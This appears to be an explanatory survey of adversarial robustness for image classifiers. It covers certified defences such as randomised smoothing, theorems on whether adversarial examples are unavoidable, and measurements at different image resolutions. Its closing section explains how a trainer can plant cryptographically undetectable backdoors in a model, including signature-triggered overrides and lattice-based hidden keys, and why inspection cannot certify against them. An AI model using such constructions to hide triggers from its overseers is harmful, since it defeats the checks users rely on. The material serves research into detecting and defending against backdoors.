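Certified accuracy at radius $r$ is the share of test pictures that the classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least $r$. A better attack can lower empirical robust accuracy but not certified accuracy. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues reached 49% at radius 0.5 and 12% at radius 3. For comparison, the Carlini–Wagner attack fooled an undefended Inception v3 with an average change of 0.32.

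Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) raised these figures in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* without training anything new. They used an existing diffusion model, which is trained to remove noise from pictures. Their method adds noise to the picture, cleans the result with one pass through the diffusion model, and gives the cleaned picture to an ordinary classifier. The theorem holds for any base classifier $f$, so the proof applies unchanged when $f$ is the diffusion model and the classifier together.

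Diffusion models normally clean a picture in hundreds of small steps. One step worked better here, because the longer process adds fresh noise at each step and creates sharp details that may belong to another label. Training the denoiser on many noise levels also helped. At $\sigma = 0.5$ on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 60.1% with a denoiser trained only at that level and 72.3% with one trained on the full range.

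Invented details remain a problem at high noise levels. At radius 3 on ImageNet, this method certified 13.1% of pictures, while an earlier method with specially trained classifiers certified 23.4%. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, reduced the problem with a form of adversarial training. They altered the added noise to make the cleaned pictures as misleading as possible, then trained the classifier on those pictures.

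In *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025) replaced the denoiser and classifier with a single network. They first trained it to produce similar internal features for the same picture at neighbouring noise levels, and then to assign labels. Their largest model certified an ImageNet picture in 1 minute 41 seconds with 100,000 copies, while the 2022 method took 3 minutes 52 seconds with 10,000 copies when they reran it.

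The table gives certified accuracy in per cent at several Euclidean radii.

| Method | ImageNet, 0.5 | ImageNet, 1.0 | ImageNet, 2.0 | ImageNet, 3.0 | CIFAR-10, 0.25 | CIFAR-10, 0.5 | CIFAR-10, 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 49 | 37 | 19 | 12 | 61 | 43 | 22 |
| Carlini and colleagues, 2022 | 71.1 | 54.3 | 29.5 | 13.1 | 79.3 | 65.5 | 35.5 |
| Lei and colleagues, 2025 | 64.0 | 51.2 | 32.6 | not given | 73.4 | 61.4 | 39.2 |
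| Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 | 74 | 64 | 40 | 29 | 69.6 | 62.8 | 46.6 |

The 2022 CIFAR-10 figures are for a classifier given extra training on cleaned pictures. The last row has the highest ImageNet figures, but they were measured on only 100 pictures, so each has a margin of error of up to ten points. On the same 100 pictures, the 2022 method with extra training reached 68%, 59%, 39% and 22%, so the gain at radius 3 looks more reliable than the gain at radius 2.

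*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports certification nearly ten times faster than ordinary smoothing. The method calculates how the noise affects a linear approximation of the network. The resulting certificate is a proof about the network itself only if the calculation also bounds the approximation error.

### Choosing the noise for each picture

No single classifier achieves a whole row of the table, because researchers train or run several at different noise levels and report the best one at each radius. With $\sigma = 0.25$, the 2022 method labelled 82.8% of unaltered ImageNet pictures correctly and certified 71.1% at radius 0.5, but none at radius 1. With $\sigma = 1$, it certified 29.5% at radius 2, but labelled only 60.0% of unaltered pictures correctly.

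In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) choose the noise level separately for each picture. An attacker might alter the picture so that the software picks a different noise level, and the theorem would then not apply, because it compares clouds of the same width. Sun and colleagues proved that the guarantee still holds if the choice stays the same throughout the certified region. They ensure this by making the choice with a second smoothed classifier, which has its own certified radius. The final radius is the smaller of the two, and the two classifiers' chances of error add up.

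Their proofs have been formalised in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. On ImageNet, one classifier of this kind certified 60.6% of pictures at radius 0.5, 48.0% at radius 1 and 17.0% at radius 2. In their tests, the 2022 method with a fixed $\sigma$ of 0.5 certified 64.4%, 52.4% and 0% at the same radii. Choosing the noise thus gives some protection at large radii but lowers the score by a few points at small ones. On CIFAR-10, it also raised the time per picture from 14 seconds to 23.

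### What the certificate covers

Within the certified radius, no attacker can change the smoothed classifier's label, however skilled they are and even if they know every weight. At $\sigma = 0.25$, the 2022 ImageNet classifier has a certified accuracy of 71.1% at radius 0.5. An attacker limited to that radius can make it give a wrong label on at most 28.9% of the test pictures, including the 17.2% it gets wrong without an attack. Both targeted and untargeted attacks fail on the other 71.1%, and the classifier is accurate enough to be useful.

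The proof applies to the ideal smoothed classifier, but the software only estimates that classifier's behaviour, so each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong. A batch of 1,000 may contain about one false certificate.

A certificate also doesn't guarantee that the label is right. If the base classifier labels 90% of the noisy copies of a cat picture "dog", the wrong label gets a radius of 0.64, and no change smaller than that will restore the correct one. An attacker who changes a picture by more than its radius may also produce one that is certified for the attacker's label. But if a received picture has a radius of 0.64 and nobody could have changed it by more than 0.5, the original must have had the same label.

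The guarantee does not cover changes larger than the radius, though an attack that uses one may still fail. Some of these changes leave the content intact. For example, a sticker that covers a tenth of a 224-by-224 photograph and changes each covered value by half the brightness range has a Euclidean norm of about 61, some twenty times the largest radius in the table.

### Why the max norm is harder

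A max-norm budget of $\epsilon$ lets the attacker move each of $d$ values by $\epsilon$, which produces a Euclidean change of up to $\epsilon\sqrt{d}$. A Euclidean radius $R$ therefore guarantees protection only for

$$\epsilon < \frac{R}{\sqrt{d}}$$

For a CIFAR-10 picture, $\sqrt{d}$ is about 55, so a radius of 0.64 covers a max-norm change of nearly 3 brightness steps. For a 224-by-224 picture, $\sqrt{d}$ is 388, and the same radius covers only 0.4 of a step. Covering the ImageNet budget of 4/255, which is 4 steps, would require a radius of 6.1. With 100,000 noisy copies, a radius that large requires noise with a standard deviation of at least 1.6, which is more than the whole range from black to white.

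A better calculation can't avoid the loss, because Cohen and colleagues proved that, if only the label probabilities are available, the changes that Gaussian noise can guarantee against form exactly a Euclidean ball. The corners of the max-norm cube stick out of this ball, and do so further as the number of input values grows.

Higher resolution partly compensates for the growth of $\sqrt{d}$, because neighbouring pixels repeat much of the same information. When a picture is four times as wide and four times as high, averaging blocks of 16 pixels cuts the noise to a quarter, so its content stays visible under four times as much noise. That would exactly offset the growth of $\sqrt{d}$, but in practice the gain is much smaller. The 2022 method certified about half the pictures at radius 0.75 on CIFAR-10 (48.7%) and at radius 1 on ImageNet (54.3%). In the max norm, these radii correspond to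 about 3.4 brightness steps on CIFAR-10 but only 0.7 on ImageNet.

### Rounding errors

The theorem assumes exact arithmetic, but a computer rounds the sum of a pixel value and its noise, and the last digits of the result can contain information about the original value. A base classifier built to use that information could return "cat" for every noisy copy of one picture and "dog" for every noisy copy of a very similar one. The software would then issue large, false certificates for both pictures. An ordinary network is unlikely to behave like this, but a dishonest supplier could build one that does, and the guarantee is meant to hold for any base classifier.

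The repair relies on image files storing brightness in whole steps. The software rounds the noise to whole steps before adding it, and computers add whole numbers exactly. The result is the same as adding exact noise and then rounding the picture. That rounding can count as the first step of the base classifier, so the theorem applies again, provided the software draws each rounded noise value with the right probability.

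A second error can occur if the computer rounds $R$ up slightly, because an attacker may then find a picture that lies just inside the stated radius but outside the true one. Rounding $R$ down at every stage of the calculation prevents this.

### Exact verification and interval bounds

Other methods prove guarantees about a network directly, without adding noise. Exact verification translates the network into a set of logical or whole-number constraints, then either finds a change within the budget that flips the label or proves that none exists. According to Cohen and colleagues, by 2019 nobody had made it work on networks with more than about 100,000 internal units, and networks of that size could be verified only if they were trained in a way that limited what they could learn.

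Interval bounds are faster but more cautious. They track the lowest and highest value that each number in the network could take, one layer at a time. In the invented classifier, suppose each pixel of the grey picture can move by 0.06. The "cat" score then lies between 1.8 and 4.2, and the "dog" score between −0.2 and 2.2. These ranges overlap, so the method can't certify "cat", even though "dog" can't overtake "cat" until the budget reaches 0.10. The lowest "cat" score requires a dark third pixel and the highest "dog" score a bright one, so they can't occur together, but the bounds don't account for this. As a result, the method certifies this picture only up to a budget of 0.05. This imprecision accumulates over many layers.

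A third approach limits how fast the scores can change. If the gap between the top two scores can shrink by at most $K$ for each unit of Euclidean distance, a gap of $m$ guarantees a radius of $m/K$. For "cat" and "dog" in the invented classifier, $m$ is 2 and $K$ is 14.4, which gives the exact distance of 0.139. The usual bound for a deep network multiplies the limits of its layers, and the product can be far too high. For example, if one layer doubles one signal and halves another, and the next layer does the reverse, each layer has a limit of 2 and the product is 4, although neither signal has grown.

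Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, avoid most of this loss by building the network from operations that preserve distances, such as rotations and shifts. They scaled the design to 2 billion weights. Certifying a picture takes one forward pass, and the guarantee has no chance of error, but accuracy is lower than with smoothing. On ImageNet, the largest model certified 22.4% of pictures at radius 1, compared with 54.3% for the 2022 smoothing method. It classified 41.0% of unaltered pictures correctly. A version trained for a radius of 0.14 certified 41.2% at that radius.

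The gap is narrower on CIFAR-10. Hu and colleagues certified 81.7% of pictures at radius 0.14 and 68.6% at 0.28, with 92.7% accuracy on unaltered pictures. The 2022 smoothing method, which used 100,000 passes for each certificate, certified 79.3% at 0.25, with 91.2% accuracy on unaltered pictures.

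## Theorems on whether vulnerability is unavoidable

Some theorems prove that, for certain kinds of data, every classifier must have adversarial examples close to almost every input. How much this matters in practice depends on whether real pictures are that kind of data.

### Two spheres in 500 dimensions

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, built a dataset simple enough to analyse exactly. Each input is a list of 500 numbers, or a point in 500-dimensional space. Half the points lie on a sphere of radius 1 and half on a sphere of radius 1.3 with the same centre. The classifier's task is to identify which sphere a point is on. A simple rule does this perfectly by checking whether the point's distance from the centre is more or less than 1.15.

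They trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 20 million new ones. They then ran a version of projected gradient descent that returned the point to its own sphere after every step, so its true label never changed. The attack still found errors, and the nearest one it found was on average 0.18 away from a random point on the inner sphere. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

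A theorem explains how such rare errors can be so close to everything. If a classifier mislabels a share $\mu$ of the inner sphere, the average distance from a random point to the nearest mislabelled one is at most about

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of dimensions and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the function from randomised smoothing that turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. Nothing else about the classifier matters.

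The proof relies on the fact that nearly every point on a high-dimensional sphere lies close to the equator, whichever direction counts as up. On a unit sphere in 500 dimensions, the heights of random points above or below the equator follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of only 0.045. An older theorem shows that errors of a given total size are farthest from the other points, on average, when they form a cap around one pole. A cap that covers 1% of the sphere must reach down to a height of 2.33 × 0.045, or about 0.10, so a typical point near the equator is about 0.10 away from it.

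Doubling that distance would require cutting the error rate from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 600,000. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs, the largest with 29 million weights. The distance to their nearest errors was about the largest the theorem allows. On this dataset, the only way to make such a network much safer is to make it more accurate.

### Zero errors is possible but easy to miss

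The theorem doesn't prove that errors are unavoidable. One of the three designs squares its inputs, and it labels a point "inner" when

$$\sum_{i=1}^{500} \alpha_i z_i^2 < 1$$

where the $z_i$ are the point's coordinates along 500 perpendicular axes and the $\alpha_i$ come from training. This rule is right everywhere if every $\alpha_i$ lies between 0.59 and 1. Trained on an unlimited supply of points, the network got all 500 right and had no adversarial examples.

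When trained on only a million points, the classifier got at least 325 of the 500 coefficients wrong, yet it made no errors on 20 million test points. A random point's length is spread over all the axes, so the errors from coefficients that are too high and too low cancel out. An attacker can instead move the point towards a single axis with a wrong coefficient. If that coefficient is 1.1, the point at distance 1 along the axis scores 1.1 and gets the wrong label.

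Ordinary training can destroy a perfect solution. When Gilmer and colleagues started the network with all its coefficients correct, further training lowered the average loss but brought adversarial examples back within 1,000 steps. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) used the distances between data points to build a near-perfect robust classifier for the spheres.

The theorem also doesn't apply to real images in any simple way. For the handwritten digits in MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues found a region that contains 1% of the digits but lies an average of 6.59 from a random digit. An ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors only 1.3 away. Its error rate therefore doesn't explain why it is so easy to attack, and a classifier with the same error rate could in principle be about five times harder to attack.

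### Half a cube is close to nearly all of it

The sphere theorem is a case of concentration of measure. In many high-dimensional spaces, any region that fills at least half the space lies close to almost every point.

For example, if brightness runs from 0 to 1, every 224-by-224 colour picture is a point in a cube with 150,528 dimensions. Nearly all of these pictures look like random noise. Half have an average brightness above 0.5, and nearly all the rest are very close to 0.5, because the average of so many random values hardly varies. More than 99.9% of all points are within a Euclidean distance of 1 of a picture in the brighter half, although opposite corners of the cube are 388 apart.

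The same holds for a region of any shape that fills half the cube. The share of the cube more than $\epsilon$ away from it is at most $e^{-\pi\epsilon^2}$, regardless of the number of pixels. This bound is 4.3% at a distance of 1 and about 3.5 in a million at a distance of 2.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, turned this into a theorem about classifiers. Take a class $c$ whose label the classifier gives to at most half of the cube. A random picture from that class is either misclassified already or within a Euclidean distance $\epsilon$ of a picture with another label, with probability at least

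$$1 - U_c\,\frac{e^{-\pi\epsilon^2}}{2\pi\epsilon}$$

The paper's statement of the theorem has $2\pi$ in the exponent, but its proof gives this version. The number $U_c$ measures how tightly the class is packed at its densest point. It is 1 if the class's pictures are spread evenly over the whole cube and 1,000 if they are spread evenly over a thousandth of it.

The pictures that get other labels fill at least half the cube, so almost every point is within $\epsilon$ of one of them. The safe pictures, which are farther than $\epsilon$ from all of them, therefore occupy a tiny volume. The fraction of a class's pictures that are safe is at most $U_c$ times that volume.

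For a class spread over the whole cube, at least 99.3% of pictures are vulnerable at a distance of 1. When $U_c$ is 1,000, the formula gives a negative number at that distance, which guarantees nothing, but at a distance of 2 it guarantees that at least 99.97% of pictures are vulnerable. Moderate packing therefore gives very little protection, and only an astronomically large $U_c$ avoids the theorem's conclusion.

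### What the cube theorem leaves open

The theorem implies little about max-norm attacks. Suppose a classifier chooses between two labels by checking whether a fixed pixel is brighter than 0.5. Each label then fills half the cube, but an attacker with a max-norm budget of 8/255 can change the answer for only about 6% of random pictures. Shafahi and colleagues found that this weakness comes from the cube itself rather than from a flaw in their proof.

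A classifier could also answer "don't know" on most of the cube. The attacker could still push pictures into that region, but might not be able to get a chosen label. Even where adversarial examples exist, they might be too hard to compute.

Shafahi and colleagues tested the common claim that high resolution causes vulnerability by enlarging MNIST digits, replacing each pixel with a square block of identical pixels. They proved that making a digit $b$ times as wide and high multiplies the Euclidean change needed to fool every classifier by exactly $b$, which leaves the change per pixel the same. In experiments, adversarially trained networks followed this rule closely, while ordinary ones became easier to attack as the digits grew.

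CIFAR-10 pictures have 3,072 values, almost as many as the 3,136 in digits enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels, but were much easier to attack, with or without adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety of the pictures in each CIFAR-10 class, which lowers $U_c$. They call the question in their title ill-posed, because the answer depends on the data, the norm and the attacker's budget.

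### Classes that fill almost no space

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, worked out when a robust classifier can exist. They call a class concentrated if nearly all its pictures fit into a volume that shrinks exponentially as the number of dimensions $n$ grows:

$$\text{volume} \le C\,e^{-n\epsilon}$$

Later work calls such a class localised, which avoids confusion with concentration of measure.

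They proved that a classifier can resist Euclidean changes of size $\epsilon$ on nearly all pictures only if at least one class is localised in this sense. A picture is safe only if it lies at least $\epsilon$ from the boundary of the region that gets its label, and nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional region is close to its boundary. For example, shrinking the radius of a ball by 0.1% in 150,528 dimensions leaves about $10^{-65}$ of its volume.

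Localisation alone doesn't guarantee a robust classifier, because two classes might occupy the same small region. If the classes also lie more than $2\epsilon$ apart, a robust classifier exists. It gives each class's label to every point within $\epsilon$ of that class. These zones don't overlap, and a picture that an attacker moves by up to $\epsilon$ stays in its own class's zone. If a few pictures break these conditions, robust accuracy falls by at most their share of the data.

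Pal and colleagues illustrate this with a sphere on which one class lies within 0.1 of a pole and the other covers the rest. The first class becomes infinitely dense at the pole, so the bound of Shafahi and colleagues is vacuous. Yet a classifier that cuts the sphere at distance 0.1 from the pole works well even under attack. The first class's distances from the pole are spread evenly between 0 and 0.1, so an attacker who can move a point by 0.01 can push only a tenth of that class across the cut and, in high dimensions, almost none of the second class.

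They take human vision and the certified classifiers for ImageNet as signs that natural images are localised. But their theorem gives no general way to build the classifier. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes learning problems in which a robust classifier exists and enough data would identify it, but no algorithm that learns only from averages over the data can find it efficiently.

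### Measuring real classes

Whether real pictures satisfy these conditions has to be measured. Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, developed a way to estimate from a dataset how close any set of errors must come to the other pictures. Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under $\ell_p$-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, explain how such an estimate caps the robust accuracy of every classifier with a given error rate. This work covered small pictures, so it couldn't show what happens as resolution rises.

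In June 2026, Goradel, Pancino and colleagues studied the effect of image resolution in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*. They shrank the same pictures to several sizes, which changed the resolution but not the content. The pictures were photographs of 15 kinds of vegetable seed (VegSeed), photographs of 30 dishes (Food-30), and AI-made pictures labelled by which of ten generators produced them (ResynthDB).

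To measure localisation, they drew the tightest box around each class, with its sides along the directions in which the class varies, and calculated

$$\lambda = -\frac{\ln(\text{volume of the box})}{n}$$

The index $\lambda$ is 0 for a class that fills the cube. An index of 0.80 means that the sides of the box average 45% of the brightness range, and an index of 2.91 means that they average about 5%. The table shows the average index over the classes in each dataset.

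| Dataset | 32 × 32 | 48 × 48 | 64 × 64 | 96 × 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 0.80 | 1.34 | 1.82 | 2.91 |
| Food-30 | 0.82 | 1.17 | 1.53 | 2.27 |
| ResynthDB | 1.28 | 1.66 | 2.02 | 2.70 |

If a class fits in such a box, its $U_c$ is at least $e^{\lambda n}$. The bound of Shafahi and colleagues then guarantees nothing until the root mean square change per value reaches about $\sqrt{\lambda/\pi}$. This threshold is half the brightness range for an index of 0.80 and 96% of the range for an index of 2.91. Two pictures of random noise differ by only 41% of the range, so the theorem applies only to attackers who may change a picture beyond recognition.

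The increase with resolution may be partly an artefact of the sample size. A 96 × 96 picture has 27,648 values, and the researchers needed more pictures per class than that. They made about 30,000 per class by flipping, rotating, cropping and filtering the originals, which number 300 per class in VegSeed. A sample barely larger than the number of dimensions probably makes the box too thin in many directions. But the conclusion would hold even with a large error. With an index of 0.08, the theorem would still guarantee nothing for changes below about 41 brightness steps per value, and real attacks need far smaller changes.

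Goradel and colleagues did not measure the separation between classes, which they consider intractable to compute for real pictures. Pal and colleagues' theorem therefore can't guarantee a robust classifier for these datasets either.

### Higher resolution still helped the attacker

Theory did not settle the question, so Goradel and colleagues trained 192 networks and attacked them. They combined four architectures with ordinary training and three defences: adversarial training, JPEG compression and a denoiser. For each network, they found the smallest mean squared change per value that made it mislabel 90% of the pictures it had labelled correctly. The table gives this threshold for the most robust network at each resolution, converted to brightness steps per value and to a Euclidean norm for the whole picture.

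| Dataset | Steps per value, 64 × 64 | Steps per value, 400 × 400 | Euclidean norm, 64 × 64 | Euclidean norm, 400 × 400 | Fall in mean squared change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 6.6 | 1.7 | 2.9 | 4.6 | 15-fold |
| Food-30 | 4.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 5.2 | 6-fold |
| ResynthDB | 2.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 22-fold |

The change per value fell on every dataset, so attacks became harder to see. The total Euclidean change still rose on every dataset, and more than doubled on Food-30, because a 400 × 400 picture has 39 times as many values. Under the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues, the Euclidean change could stay constant if the classes had a fixed $U_c$, and the mean squared change would then fall 39-fold. If the larger pictures were enlarged copies, as in the MNIST test, the mean squared change would not fall. The measured falls lie between these two cases.

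Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is geometry, the data or the design of neural networks.

### Labels that cover too much

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, suggest that the networks themselves cause the vulnerability. They compared the real pictures in a class with all the inputs that a network confidently puts in that class. To sample those inputs, they started from random noise and followed the gradient until the network gave the class a probability above 90%. They estimated how many dimensions each set occupies by counting the directions in which its pictures vary substantially.

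Real pictures of one CIFAR-10 class varied in about 10 directions. The inputs that an ordinary network put in the class varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 directions, and most looked like noise. A region that extends in almost every direction passes close to almost every picture, including pictures of other classes. In a simplified model that treats the region as an ellipsoid, the squared distance from a random picture to the region fell from about 500 to about 50 as the region's number of dimensions rose from a few to all 3,072.

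Among the 18 networks measured, those with smaller regions had higher robust accuracy, but even the most robust had regions of about 250 dimensions. The correlation fits the proposed explanation but doesn't prove it, since adversarial training could shrink the regions and improve robustness separately. Samples that start from noise may also keep much of that noise, which would inflate the dimension count for networks that need only a small change to the input.

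If this explanation is right, the localisation of real classes offers little protection, because current networks don't learn regions that match them. Targeted attacks would also be easier, because the region a network learns for the target class is large.

### The price of choosing the label

The cube theorem covers only attacks that accept any wrong label. Goradel and colleagues extended it to a chosen one. They assume that each label's region fills at least some fixed fraction $V_0$ of the cube, however many pixels the pictures have. This region may be much smaller than half the cube, so concentration of measure doesn't apply to it directly. But expanding it by a distance of about

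$$\epsilon_0 = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/V_0)}{\pi}}$$

makes it fill at least half, and the argument for untargeted attacks then works as before. A chosen label therefore costs the attacker at most a fixed extra distance. That distance is 0.93 if the target has a fifteenth of the cube and 1.48 if it has a thousandth. Even a label with $10^{-100}$ of the cube costs only 8.6.

If $\gamma$ is the mean squared change that an untargeted attack needs, a targeted one needs at most

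$$\gamma_{\text{target}} = \gamma\left(1 + 2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/V_0)}{\pi n \gamma}}\right)^2$$

The factor of 2 leaves a margin. For a fixed $\gamma$, the overhead disappears as $n$ grows.

For a colour picture of 400 × 400 pixels, $n$ is 480,000. The measured $\gamma$ on VegSeed at that size was $4.32 \times 10^{-5}$, so $\pi n \gamma$ is about 65. If the 15 labels share the cube equally, $\ln(1/V_0)$ is 2.71. The square root in the formula is then 0.204, and the result is $1.408^2$, or about 1.98. A targeted attack should therefore need up to about twice the mean squared change of an untargeted one, or 1.4 times the change per value.

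The table shows the measured ratios at a 90% success rate, again for the most robust networks. The last two columns are for the target label that was hardest to reach.

| Dataset | 64 × 64 | 128 × 128 | 256 × 256 | 400 × 400 | Hardest label, 64 × 64 | Hardest label, 400 × 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 3.82 | 3.32 | 2.17 | 2.25 | 6.25 | 3.15 |
| Food-30 | 3.56 | 3.17 | 2.92 | 2.63 | 5.46 | 4.41 |
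| ResynthDB | 3.46 | 2.27 | 2.52 | 3.90 | 6.46 | 6.48 |

On VegSeed at 400 × 400, the measured ratio was 2.25, slightly above the calculated ceiling of 1.98. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because real classes violate its assumption of a modest $U_c$ and the labels may not share the cube equally. The attacker needed about 2.5 brightness steps per value for an average target, compared with 1.7 for any wrong label.

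Goradel and colleagues emphasise that the absolute gap between targeted and untargeted attacks shrank as resolution increased on all three datasets. Some of that shrinkage is to be expected, since both kinds of attack needed less change per value. The ratio between the changes they needed is more informative, and it fell on VegSeed and Food-30 but not on ResynthDB. Goradel and colleagues suggest that the ResynthDB ratios are sensitive to numerical error because the changes are so small.

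The formula suggests another reason. The overhead vanishes only if the Euclidean size of the untargeted attack keeps growing, so that the fixed extra distance becomes small by comparison. On ResynthDB, that size grew only from 0.9 to 1.3, and the formula still allows a ratio of 5.6 at the highest resolution.

The fixed distance also roughly matches measurements on ImageNet. Against Inception v3, the Carlini–Wagner attack needed 0.64 more Euclidean change to reach a random target label than when any wrong label would do, and 1.90 more to reach the hardest target. These figures lie on either side of the 1.48 calculated for a label that occupies a thousandth of the cube. In the tests by Goradel and colleagues, every combination of original and target class was within the attacker's practical reach.

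### A key that only the trainer holds

These theorems concern weaknesses that arise by themselves, but whoever trains a classifier can also plant one, as Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loans. The company returns an accurate classifier but keeps a secret key that lets it get any loan approved by changing a few insignificant digits of the application.

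One construction works for any classifier and uses digital signatures, which are made with a secret key and checked with a public key. The trainer adds a check to the classifier that treats part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the classifier gives the answer the trainer wants instead of its normal one. Ordinary inputs essentially never contain a valid signature, so accuracy stays the same.

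This construction assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Much of cryptography depends on this assumption, though nobody has proved it. If it holds, no efficient program without the key can find an input on which the altered classifier differs from the original. Someone who studies the weights might notice the signature check but couldn't pass it.

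Another construction hides the backdoor even from someone who has all the weights and the training data. It applies to a simple type of network that computes

$$h(x) = \operatorname{sign}\Big(\sum_i w_i \cos\big(2\pi(g_i \cdot x + b_i)\big)\Big)$$

where the lists $g_i$ are random and only the weights $w_i$ come from training. A dishonest trainer draws the $g_i$ so that adding a secret list of numbers to any input shifts every $g_i \cdot x$ by almost exactly a half, plus some whole number. Because $\cos(2\pi(t + \tfrac12)) = -\cos(2\pi t)$, every term changes sign, and so does the answer. The trainer otherwise follows the prescribed training method exactly.

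To tell these lists from truly random ones, an efficient program would have to solve lattice problems, such as estimating the shortest distance between points of a regular grid in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe these problems are hard even for quantum computers and base new encryption methods on them, but their hardness is also unproven.

The theorem also rules out any efficient program that can inspect a network's weights and certify robust networks without ever certifying a vulnerable one. Such a program could tell an honestly trained, robust network from its backdoored counterpart. Randomised smoothing avoids this obstacle because it changes the classifier instead of inspecting it, but a trainer who knows how much noise the user will add can design a backdoor key that changes inputs by more than the certified radius. Further training may not help either, since Goldwasser and colleagues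 show how to rewrite any network so that gradient descent leaves its weights unchanged.

The construction that stays hidden under full inspection also has weaknesses. Anyone who sees an input before and after the change can subtract one version from the other to get the key. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) note that the construction works only for networks with one hidden layer. They add that someone without the key can efficiently find adversarial examples at least as strong as the trainer's, so the key gives the trainer no real advantage.

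Their own construction covers deep networks and gives the trainer an advantage that outsiders provably can't match, again assuming that lattice problems are hard. It requires a first layer of fixed random weights that compresses the input, followed by layers that neither stretch nor shrink distances too much. The honest and backdoored networks are so similar statistically that even someone with unlimited computing power could rarely tell them apart. But this key only lets the trainer find a very different input that produces almost the same output as a given one. That could cause a false match, though it doesn't let the trainer steer the classifier to a chosen label.
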